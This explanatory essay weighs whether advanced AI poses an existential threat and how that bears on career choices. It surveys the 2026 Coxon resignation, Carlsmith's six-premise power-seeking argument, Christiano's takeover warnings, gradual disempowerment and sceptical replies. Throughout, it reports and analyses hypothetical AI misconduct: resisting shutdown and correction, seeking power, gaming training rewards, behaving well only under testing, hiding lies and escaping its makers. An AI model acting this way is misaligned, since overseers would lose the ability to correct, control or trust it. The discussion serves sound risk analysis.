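# Is advanced AI an existential threat, and should the answer shape a person's career?

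## What is being asked, and why are there two questions?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will kill all humans or permanently end humanity's control over its future. Some researchers think this is more likely than not by the end of the century, some think the probability is close to zero, and some think nobody can sensibly estimate it. The disagreement affects people's career choices. Some have changed careers to reduce the risk, and others have left or turned down jobs at the companies that build the most powerful systems. It is less obvious what someone who doubts the case for existential risk should do.

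In September 2026, two employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held much the same belief about the danger of AI but made opposite choices about whether to stay. Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He thought staff at Anthropic had, but that they pressed on because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, did not resign, but he replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic had no plan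 yet for making a superintelligent system safe and was not clearly on track to find one.

Coxon's reasons had as much to do with AI companies as with AI itself. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

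Hubinger had explained his own choice years earlier, in *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (2023). He thought working close to the newest models would improve his research. He granted that Anthropic's work on making models more powerful did harm, for instance by sharpening competition between companies. But he was pessimistic about the risk, and thought pessimists should often favour plans that might go very well or very badly, such as building leading models to study their safety and gain influence over other companies. He said he was quite uncertain about all this.

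Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made yet another choice, to keep running the company. Five days after the resignation, he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed (paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). Amodei had just published an essay calling for slower development, though not a halt. Coxon told ABC News that he thought the essay was "great" (*Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026).

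One man left, one stayed to work on the problem, and one kept building. They differ about what a person inside such a company can achieve and whether being there makes matters better or worse. The probability of disaster can't be what divides them, because none of them thought the danger was small.

The episode is much weaker as evidence about the danger itself. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon named no project that anyone could shut down and no case of a company ignoring a warning. Hubinger's 10% is one well-placed person's judgement. A doubter can reasonably read both posts and remain just as doubtful.

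### What would count as an existential catastrophe

The danger is usually called "doom", which is a bad word for careful discussion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described it as a catch-all for several kinds of disaster, from people using AI as a weapon to AI systems escaping human control.

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's power over its own future. In the second case, people might survive, perhaps in some comfort, while AI systems made every decision that mattered and humans could never regain control.

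One person's estimates for extinction and disempowerment can be far apart. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* summarises the views of an unnamed computer science professor who works on alignment at a major AI company. This researcher gives a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it causes permanent human disempowerment by then. The two outcomes must overlap, since the figures add up to more than 100%. If the 85% includes extinction, the researcher gives a 60% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The researcher could therefore honestly answer a question about "the chance of doom" with either 25% or 85%.

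An existential catastrophe is a disaster from which humanity never recovers. If someone used AI to design a virus that killed two billion people, it would be the worst event in history, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never rebuild. The same goes for a dictatorship that used AI to watch everyone for fifty years and then fell.

Public statements often blur these distinctions. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in the week of Coxon's resignation, wrote that people would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without better alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result. Permanent loss of control would probably meet the definition even if nobody died. His further claim, that most people could die, falls short of extinction. Amodei's earlier estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really,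 really badly" is vaguer still. Axios set it beside Hubinger's 10% for extinction, though the two were answering different questions.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is also different from superintelligence. AGI is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, while superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. News reports tend to blur the two. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) explained AGI as AI "more capable than humans" and superintelligent models as ones "whose powers exceed human capabilities", but those descriptions mean the same thing. The difference may matter a lot to a doubter. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived" in response to a new OpenAI model. Someone could agree with him and still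 think superintelligence is a long way off, or impossible.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. It does not require malice or anything like consciousness. It differs from misuse. If a terrorist asks an AI system for help with a weapon, and the system helps because it was built to obey any user, it has done what its makers intended. The problem then lies with the user and with the makers' choice to build an AI system that obeys anyone.

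Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) divides preventing misalignment into two tasks. The first is supervising systems smarter than their supervisors, who can no longer tell good work from bad by looking at it. The second is making sure that a system behaves well for the right reasons, so that it still behaves well when nobody can check. Hubinger thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but he worries about later ones, especially if companies train them on long real-world tasks, such as running a business for profit. Such training could reward power-seeking, which means gaining resources, influence or protection from shutdown because these help with almost any aim. A person can therefore find today's chatbots helpful and harmless and still expect serious trouble from later ones.

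### Three quantities that people run together

The argument "there's a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, so you should work on it" is missing two steps: how much one more person's work would change that chance, and how much is at stake if it does change.

A little notation helps. Let *p* be the chance of an existential catastrophe if a certain person spends their life on something else, and let *p′* be the chance if the same person takes a job meant to reduce the risk. The difference the person makes is *q* = *p* − *p′*. Let *V* be the value of avoiding the catastrophe. The expected value of a choice is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Leaving aside everything else the job might do, taking it raises expected value by

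*q* × *V*.

The chance of catastrophe, *p*, does not appear in that product. It only limits how much risk anyone can remove. Suppose Anna thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20%, but she has no relevant skills and believes her work would lower it by one in a billion. Ben thinks the chance is only 2%, but he is well placed and believes his work would lower it by one in ten million. Ben has a hundred times as much reason as Anna to take the job, even though he thinks catastrophe is a tenth as likely.

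The difference *q* can also be negative, because a job may do more to speed up a dangerous technology than to make it safe. Hubinger's admission about Anthropic's effect on competition implies that this could happen.

*q* can also be tiny for one more person even when the work as a whole matters enormously. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* made nearly this argument to Hubinger. The commenter thought alignment was on track, partly because Anthropic's researchers were doing so well at it. If everyone stopped, "we'd be in terrible shape", but the people already at work seemed to be enough, so in the commenter's view everybody else should do something else. Economists would call this a claim about the marginal contribution, meaning what the next person adds, rather than the total. The commenter may be wrong about the facts, and Hubinger's essay gives reasons to expect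 harder problems later that present methods will not solve. But the reasoning is sound, and a high estimate of the total danger does not refute it.

*V* depends on whose lives a person counts. Someone who counts only people now alive counts about eight billion. With Ben's figure of one in ten million, that comes to 800 lives in expectation, which is a lot for one career if the figure is roughly right. Someone who also counts everyone who might be born over the next million years will get a far larger number, but many people don't count that way. One commenter on *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a forum discussion of an interview, saw little evidence that people care about outcomes even thousands of years ahead, and thought that those who value future people equally are much rarer than the forum's regulars suppose. So two people who agree on *p* and *q* could still disagree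 about the job because they assign different values to *V*.

### Four kinds of doubter

People doubt different parts of the case for working on AI risk, so a reply that persuades one skeptic may not address another's doubts.

The simplest kind of doubter thinks extinction is unlikely. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, many serious researchers put the chance of extinction far below Hubinger's figure. Some put it at effectively zero because they think the field is not heading for the leap in capability that the fear depends on. One in a hundred and one in a billion are both low estimates, but someone who sees a one-in-a-hundred chance that everyone alive will die is not dismissing the idea.

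Another doubter cannot settle on an estimate. This person has read both sides, found each persuasive while reading it, and might say 2% on Monday and 20% on Friday. Axios noted that inside AI companies, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. If so, some of the people who quote numbers with apparent confidence are nearly as unsure as this doubter.

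A more radical doubter thinks the numbers carry no information, whether the experts' average is 1% or 5%. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on a forum for people who try to do the most good they can, comes close to this view. It cites Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting as evidence that specialists overestimate dangers from their own field and that accuracy falls quickly as forecasts reach further ahead. It argues that forecasts beyond a few years are "almost useless" for policy. It also points out that the historical rate of human extinction is zero, but concedes that this is only mild comfort. The objection to long-range forecasts applies strongly to those for 2100, like the ones from the researcher AI Impacts interviewed, and less to Hubinger's, which covers a decade. Someone who rejects all such numbers still has to choose a job.

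The remaining doubter accepts that the risk is real but doubts that working on it helps. People reach this view for nearly opposite reasons. The commenter who told Hubinger that alignment already had enough people working on it thought the work was going well. Amadori, in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* (2026), thinks that almost every plan for surviving superintelligence fails and that only worldwide limits on developing it would work. He works at ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the danger, so he plainly believes that some work is worth doing. But a reader who accepts his verdict on the other plans, and who also thinks governments will never agree to such limits, has no reason to join in. New evidence that AI is dangerous would not change this doubter's mind, because the doubt is about *q*.

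The same person may think the risk is low, distrust their own estimate of it, and suspect that work to reduce the risk does no good anyway.

### Joining and declining

Safety work is research, policy, security or advocacy meant to lower the risk from AI. Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful. A person choosing a career can ask whether to take up safety work and, separately, whether to refuse capabilities work. Deciding against safety work does not commit them to accepting capabilities work. For example, a doctor might decide that a 1% risk is too small a reason to give up medicine for AI policy, but still think it far too large to increase by taking a high-paid capabilities job.

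The two choices also involve different sacrifices. A person who joins safety work gives up years in which they could have done some other good, so a doubter will want evidence that the work achieves something. Declining capabilities work may mean giving up a lot of money and some fascinating problems, but it leaves almost every other occupation open. The hard questions there are whether refusing makes any difference if someone equally able takes the job the next week, and whether a person should refuse even if it doesn't.

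When the two questions are separated, the choices Coxon and Hubinger made in September 2026 look less opposed. Coxon stopped doing capabilities work. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and gains most of its general ability. Hubinger continued to work on alignment. One could consistently think that both chose well. Some disagreement remains, because Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, when he might have asked to move to a safety team. He also asked researchers at AI companies in general whether they should keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'". *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, objected that he would have done more good by raising his concerns from within.

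Safety jobs at AI companies are awkward because they raise both questions at once. The researcher may make the models safer, but also works for a business that makes them more powerful. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worries about existential risk from AI, joined Anthropic in part to help design Claude's character. He was not confident that it was the best place for him, but he thought the idea was plausible enough to test by going there. If he had taken a safety job at a university instead, he would still have had to ask whether the work would help, but not whether he should work for a company that builds what he fears.

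## What is the argument that advanced AI could destroy or disempower humanity?

Most arguments for existential risk from AI rest on the same basic claim. If people build systems that plan better than humans do and pursue aims their makers did not intend, those systems will have reason to take power and to stop anyone from taking it back. This claim does not establish how likely any of this is. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the argument into six premises and assigns a probability to each. Carlsmith wrote it years before he joined Anthropic, while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funded research on AI risk.

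Each premise takes the earlier ones as true, and all of them concern the years up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works in the real world (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to use anyway, are much easier to build than systems that wouldn't (40%).
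4. Some of these systems, once in use, seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total (65%).
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The systems in the first premise outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They choose actions by working out which ones lead to a particular result. They also know enough about the world to predict what would happen if someone tried to turn them off. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, makes plans but doesn't meet this last condition, because it models only the game. A system could meet all three conditions without being AGI, so the argument doesn't need superintelligence.

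The argument doesn't require AI to have inner desires either. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, a guide for people choosing careers, uses the example of a self-driving car. Saying the car has the goal of reaching its destination helps us predict what it will do, whatever is going on inside it.

The second premise rests mostly on how useful planning is. Running a company or a research programme requires planning over months and accounting for other people, so anyone who wants to automate such work will want a system that can do the same. Carlsmith adds that training might produce planning even if nobody intended it. He gives the premise a 20% chance of being false because many narrow systems, working together, might do the same jobs without planning in this way. He is wary of claims that a task requires some humanlike ability, because such claims have often been wrong.

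### Why many different aims lead to power-seeking

Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electricity grid for two towns, and a flaw in its aims makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. As it stands, the fault is serious but threatens only people in town B, and the operators notice it and switch the system off.

If the system could also plan strategically, it would have reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it keep town A supplied. It would also have reason to prevent the operators from switching it off, since it can't supply the town while off, and to stop engineers from correcting its aims, since a corrected system would start sending electricity to town B. The original aim doesn't include gaining power or surviving, but the system would have reason to pursue both because they help it achieve that aim. The same would be true if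 its aim were to win at chess or cure a disease.

Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because planners with very different final aims converge on the same intermediate ones. The usual list includes survival, keeping one's final aims unchanged, greater abilities, better technology and more resources. An early OpenAI experiment showed something similar on a small scale. Researchers trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room, rewarding the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. The agents learned to grab blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although they got no reward for touching them. But the agents were simple, and nobody was trying to train them out of this behavior.

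In reply to the objection that many intelligent people have no interest in power, Carlsmith argues that their interest depends on how hard power is to get. Few people will devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Laws, rivals and limited ability make power hard to get for nearly everyone, and conscience rules out many ways of getting it. An AI system much more capable than the people around it might gain power easily, and it would have a conscience only if its training had produced one.

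He treats instrumental convergence as a prediction that could turn out false. Training might give a system the habit of never considering plans to seize power, much as most people don't consider murder in daily life. He thinks this would be hard to achieve, because the system would have to understand that power would serve its aims and yet ignore that fact every time. Short-term aims would also make power-seeking less likely, since power often takes time to become useful, but people will want to automate long-term projects too.

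### How training can produce aims nobody chose

All this matters mainly because developers can't write the right aims into a modern AI system as they would write a line of code. They train the system until it scores well on some measure, and then they look at how it behaves.

The measure used to train an AI system may reward the wrong behaviour. Carlsmith describes a boat race in which researchers rewarded a system for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Human judgement is a better measure, but it can fail too. When people rated a robot hand on how well it grasped an object, the system learned to place the hand so that it only appeared to be grasping. Raters can reward only what they can see, and they will see less of what matters as systems take on work that people can't follow.

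Even a perfect measure of success may not give a system the intended goal. Suppose a system is trained to find the exit of a maze, and every exit in training has a green arrow beside it. The system gets full marks whether it has learned to look for exits or for green arrows, and nobody can tell which until it is tried in a maze with the arrow somewhere else. The standard real-world comparison is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who care about sex, status and safety, and who invented birth control.

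Advanced systems will understand what people want, but they could still pursue something else. A system that also understands its own situation has a reason to behave well during testing, because developers release systems that pass. A good test result then can't distinguish a system with the right aims from one that has the wrong aims and is waiting to act on them.

This is the reasoning behind the third premise, but Carlsmith still gives that premise only a 40% probability. He argues that a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and that its makers can limit those situations, its abilities and its access to the outside world. He also thinks that training hard against any visible power-seeking might help a lot.

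### Why people might release such a system and fail to stop it

A cleaning robot that kills its owners' cats won't sell well, so the AI systems to worry about are the useful ones. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than humans. The chimps will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment, but they don't care about people and would take over if they saw a good chance. At first the scientists keep them in a laboratory. Then a pandemic starts, or a rival country begins asking its own chimps for military advice, and it becomes very hard to keep them there.

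Competition makes this worse, because a developer that releases a risky system keeps the profit but shares the danger with everyone else. As more companies and governments become able to build such systems, the chance that at least one of them will be careless also grows. However, Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and frighten people, which is partly why he gives the fourth premise 65% rather than more. That premise requires $1 trillion in damage, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

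It is a big step from there to the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. After a serious failure, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or sign treaties. Accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, for example. But a hurried repair could hide the fault. If developers punish a system for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they won't catch. People can also ignore a warning for a long time, as they did after scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

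The systems might steal money, hack into computers and copy themselves, or persuade people to help them. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which hundreds of millions of copies of one system work throughout the economy with the same hidden aim. Humans could lose control of their future without any single system ruling the world, just as chimpanzees have no say in theirs even though no single human rules the world.

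The sixth and last premise is needed because AI systems might conceivably build a good future without us. Carlsmith doubts that greater intelligence brings better aims, since a program built to lose at chess would get better at losing as it got smarter. His 95% also reflects his definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under the definition given earlier, permanent loss of human control is itself a catastrophe, so the premise is automatically true.

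### What the multiplication gives

Because each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold, the chance that all six hold is their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Carlsmith gives 40% to both the third premise, about how hard safe systems are to build, and the fifth, about whether the trouble grows until humanity loses control. If both were 80% and the other four stayed the same, the product would be about 21%. If both were 10%, it would be about 0.3%. Two people could therefore agree on four of the six premises and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of 64.

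Progress in AI is mainly evidence for the first two premises. Companies already sell AI agents that carry out long tasks, so a reader in late 2026 might treat both premises as nearly certain. Setting them to 100% raises the overall probability only to about 10%. Anyone who accepts this argument but gets a much higher figure must be more pessimistic than Carlsmith was in 2021 about alignment, about how people will respond, or both.

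By May 2022 he had become more pessimistic and put the total above 10%. He had never held the 5% firmly. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for every premise, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. The six premises help people find where they disagree, but the reviewers of his report, who had read the same arguments, still gave totals from 0.00002% to over 77%. A person could reach the bottom of that range by giving each premise a little under 8%, and the top by giving each about 96%.

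Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of separate premises makes the answer too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger from AI for more than two decades, calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more stages lowers the total probability. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can give at most 53% to a conclusion with six premises and at most 12% to one with twenty, however good the evidence is. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they judge the later ones. In a world where misaligned systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, the fifth premise might look much more likely than it does now. A catastrophe could also happen by a route that skips one of the premises.

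Carlsmith accepts the last point and would add a percentage point or two for it. He replies to the rest that an argument with few premises has the opposite fault, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong, and some outcomes do need many conditions. He also redid the calculation with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, since he already had the six-premise version in his head. He mentions a bias in the other direction as well, because most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who worry about it.

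All these figures are estimates of *p*. 80,000 Hours, which wants readers to take up the work, also claims that the problem is neglected and that people can make progress on it. Carlsmith left that claim aside.

### Christiano's three-year warning

Paul Christiano gives a higher number and a much nearer date. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long believed AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In November 2026 he opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In the takeover he described, AI systems would run the world in pursuit of their own goals, and anyone who tried to stop them, even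 a president, would have as little hope as one person fighting the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

Christiano's explanation starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method he helped invent that companies use to train their models. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more common. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he and Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who hosted the lectures, both regard the method as a temporary fix. It rewards a model for scoring well, which is different from teaching it to help people, and models are learning to game the scoring. The robot hand had the same problem, but these models are far more capable. Christiano also said that models can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what the tester seems to be looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert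 warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Developers would then have trouble trusting test results, especially for the systems that most need testing.

In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He said the risk of takeover over that year was nearer 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers pressed on without precautions. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply that humans would lose control in well over 30% of the cases where superintelligence arrived. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's board.

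So Christiano must assume that AI will soon improve very quickly, that methods for controlling it won't keep pace, and that companies won't stop to let them catch up. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano changed his mind partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Those results are good evidence that capabilities are growing fast, but they aren't evidence of what the systems would do with power, so someone could accept his timeline and still disagree with his estimate of the risk.

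### Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, goes much further. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They are nearly certain that everyone would die if anyone built a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They are not certain that anyone will build one, and they want governments to prevent it worldwide.

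They start from the same facts about training as Carlsmith but draw a harsher conclusion. Developers grow an AI system rather than design it, and they understand little about how it works. They argue that its aims will therefore be strange and only loosely related to what its developers wanted, much as a taste for artificial sweetener is only loosely related to the need for calories. Hardly any such aims would be best served by a world with humans in it. A superintelligence would need our resources or want us out of the way, and it would win the resulting conflict.

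They also think there will be no second attempt. Engineers made aircraft safe by studying crashes, but a method for controlling AI has to work the first time it is used on a system that could defeat everyone. Until then, engineers can test it only on systems too weak to do that.

This version therefore has to assume that partly successful alignment is almost worthless, that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over, and that no combination of governments, defences and other AI systems could hold a superintelligence back. It also requires great confidence in each step, since to be 96% sure of a conclusion that rests on four separate steps, a person must be about 99% sure of each one. Yudkowsky would answer that this is the multiple-stage fallacy again, because the steps aren't separate and all follow from building something far more capable than humanity without knowing how to choose its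 aims. If he is right, a probability that high is less excessive than it looks. But the argument then depends almost entirely on the claim that present methods can't get the aims close enough, and Carlsmith thought that claim much less clear.

### Losing control without a takeover

In every version of the argument so far, AI systems seize power. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI system tries to take it.

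One argument is that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, refuse orders or leave. If AI systems come to do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. A company that keeps humans in charge of decisions loses business to one that doesn't. A government that draws its revenue from automated industry has less reason to care what its citizens think. Each change might look sensible, and people might be richer for a while, but they would have less and less power to object if things went wrong.

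This kind of catastrophe could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Completely solving the technical alignment problem in Carlsmith's third premise would therefore not prevent it, and a doubter who finds power-seeking machines far-fetched has not yet answered this argument.

This argument also depends on demanding assumptions. AI must replace people almost everywhere, including in politics and the armed forces. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. People must also fail to protect their position during the years when they still have votes, property and the law on their side, and later generations must be unable to reverse the loss. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing that loss would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and basic research into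 how to keep human influence strong. Much of that work would fall to economists, lawyers and political scientists.

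## What are the strongest reasons to doubt the argument?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a detailed alternative to the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the world a great deal, but over decades and with people in charge throughout. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but deny that capable systems must therefore end up with power that humans can't take back.

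### Will AI spread too slowly to take over?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that after a method such as the language model is invented, companies still have to build products with it, and people have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first generating station, because owners had to redesign the whole factory to benefit from it.

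Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. There are good reasons for this caution. Epic, a health software company, made a tool for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

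The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI takes over AI research and soon reaches superintelligence. The reply argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study had found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. In *AI 2027*, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its newest model for its own research without anyone's permission.

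This reply seems right about where the danger lies, and Narayanan and Kapoor have since made a similar distinction. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain that slow adoption supports their view about jobs, while their view about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. A criminal with an AI model doesn't have to wait for a hospital to rewrite its procedures, and neither would an AI system that had escaped from its makers. Their 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, where fast adoption might do the most harm.

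Slow adoption is still a strong objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose argument depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere. It is a much weaker objection to scenarios in which an AI system seizes power from inside the company that built it.

### How much power can intelligence bring?

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people should worry about AI's power rather than its intelligence. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power over their surroundings, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they think AI systems should be compared with people who use AI. They add that chance limits how well anyone can do at many tasks, and that skilled people are already near that limit. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting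 events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

People can check these predictions, and one already looks doubtful. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted in May 2026, cites figures from the Forecasting Research Institute showing that language models had overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting and were about 20% behind the best human forecasters. On a straight-line projection, they would catch up by the middle of 2027.

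On persuasion, the same reply cites an experiment in which GPT-4, tailoring its arguments to its opponent, won most one-to-one debates against humans. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor were talking about persuading people who have something to lose. The reply also mentions people who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Those deaths are alarming, but they don't show whether chatbots persuade better than people do.

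The AI Futures Project grants that some tasks have a ceiling but sees no reason to put it at the level of the best human alive. People keep breaking records as populations grow and tools improve, so it would be odd if the current champion had reached the limit. In chess, for example, a strong player working with a computer could for some years beat the computer alone, but by about 2013 the human had nothing to add. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that chess rewards rapid calculation, which few real tasks do. Their answer is weaker now, because AI has also made progress on tasks that don't depend on fast reactions. It has far surpassed people at predicting the shapes of proteins, and it has found new proofs for mathematical problems that people had spent years on.

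Comparing AI with people who use AI reassures us only if the AI helping those people is on their side. If the assistants share the hidden fault of the system they are meant to contain, having more of them doesn't help.

A narrower version of the objection remains. The clearest superhuman results come from tasks where a computer or an experiment can check the answer. Taking over a country isn't like that, because nobody can practise it millions of times and score each attempt.

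### Can AI improve itself out of reach?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine much cleverer than any human could design still better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces today's talk of "recursive self-improvement" to this idea. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on it, but the most alarming timelines do, since few people expect superintelligence within a few years unless AI does much of the work of building it.

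Whether such a process keeps speeding up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes a year to build, and each generation does research twice as fast as the one before. If each generation needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27. Progress slows down, even though AI is doing all the work. If each generation needs only one and a half times as much research, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and every later generation arrives within four years of the start. In reality, chips and electricity would run out long before that, but AI might improve enormously first.

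There is some reason to expect the slower case. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years, yet the same basic design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. They cite an analysis of more than a billion citations which found that new ideas gain influence less easily in fields that publish more. They expect AI to do a gradually increasing share of AI research, with no single moment of take-off. The AI Futures Project agrees that the increase will be gradual but thinks it will also be extremely fast.

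AI agents did badly in 2026 when they had to run whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who had written those papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 and were clearly rejected. The agents had tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half the money unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they tended to add caveats instead of changing the research.

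The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, two papers is a tiny sample, and newer models have come out since. But tests of newer models support the same conclusion. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could find a training technique as good as one that humans had recently invented. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) tested 13 models on 45 AI research tasks. The strongest, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap between the starting score and the best possible one. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. A perfect score may be out of reach for human researchers too, so these percentages don't measure how close AI is to replacing them.

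Evidence from inside an AI company looks rather different. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports its investigation in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at the time.

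METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation. Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and stresses that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. Strong diminishing returns would be the first sign of the slower case in the example above.

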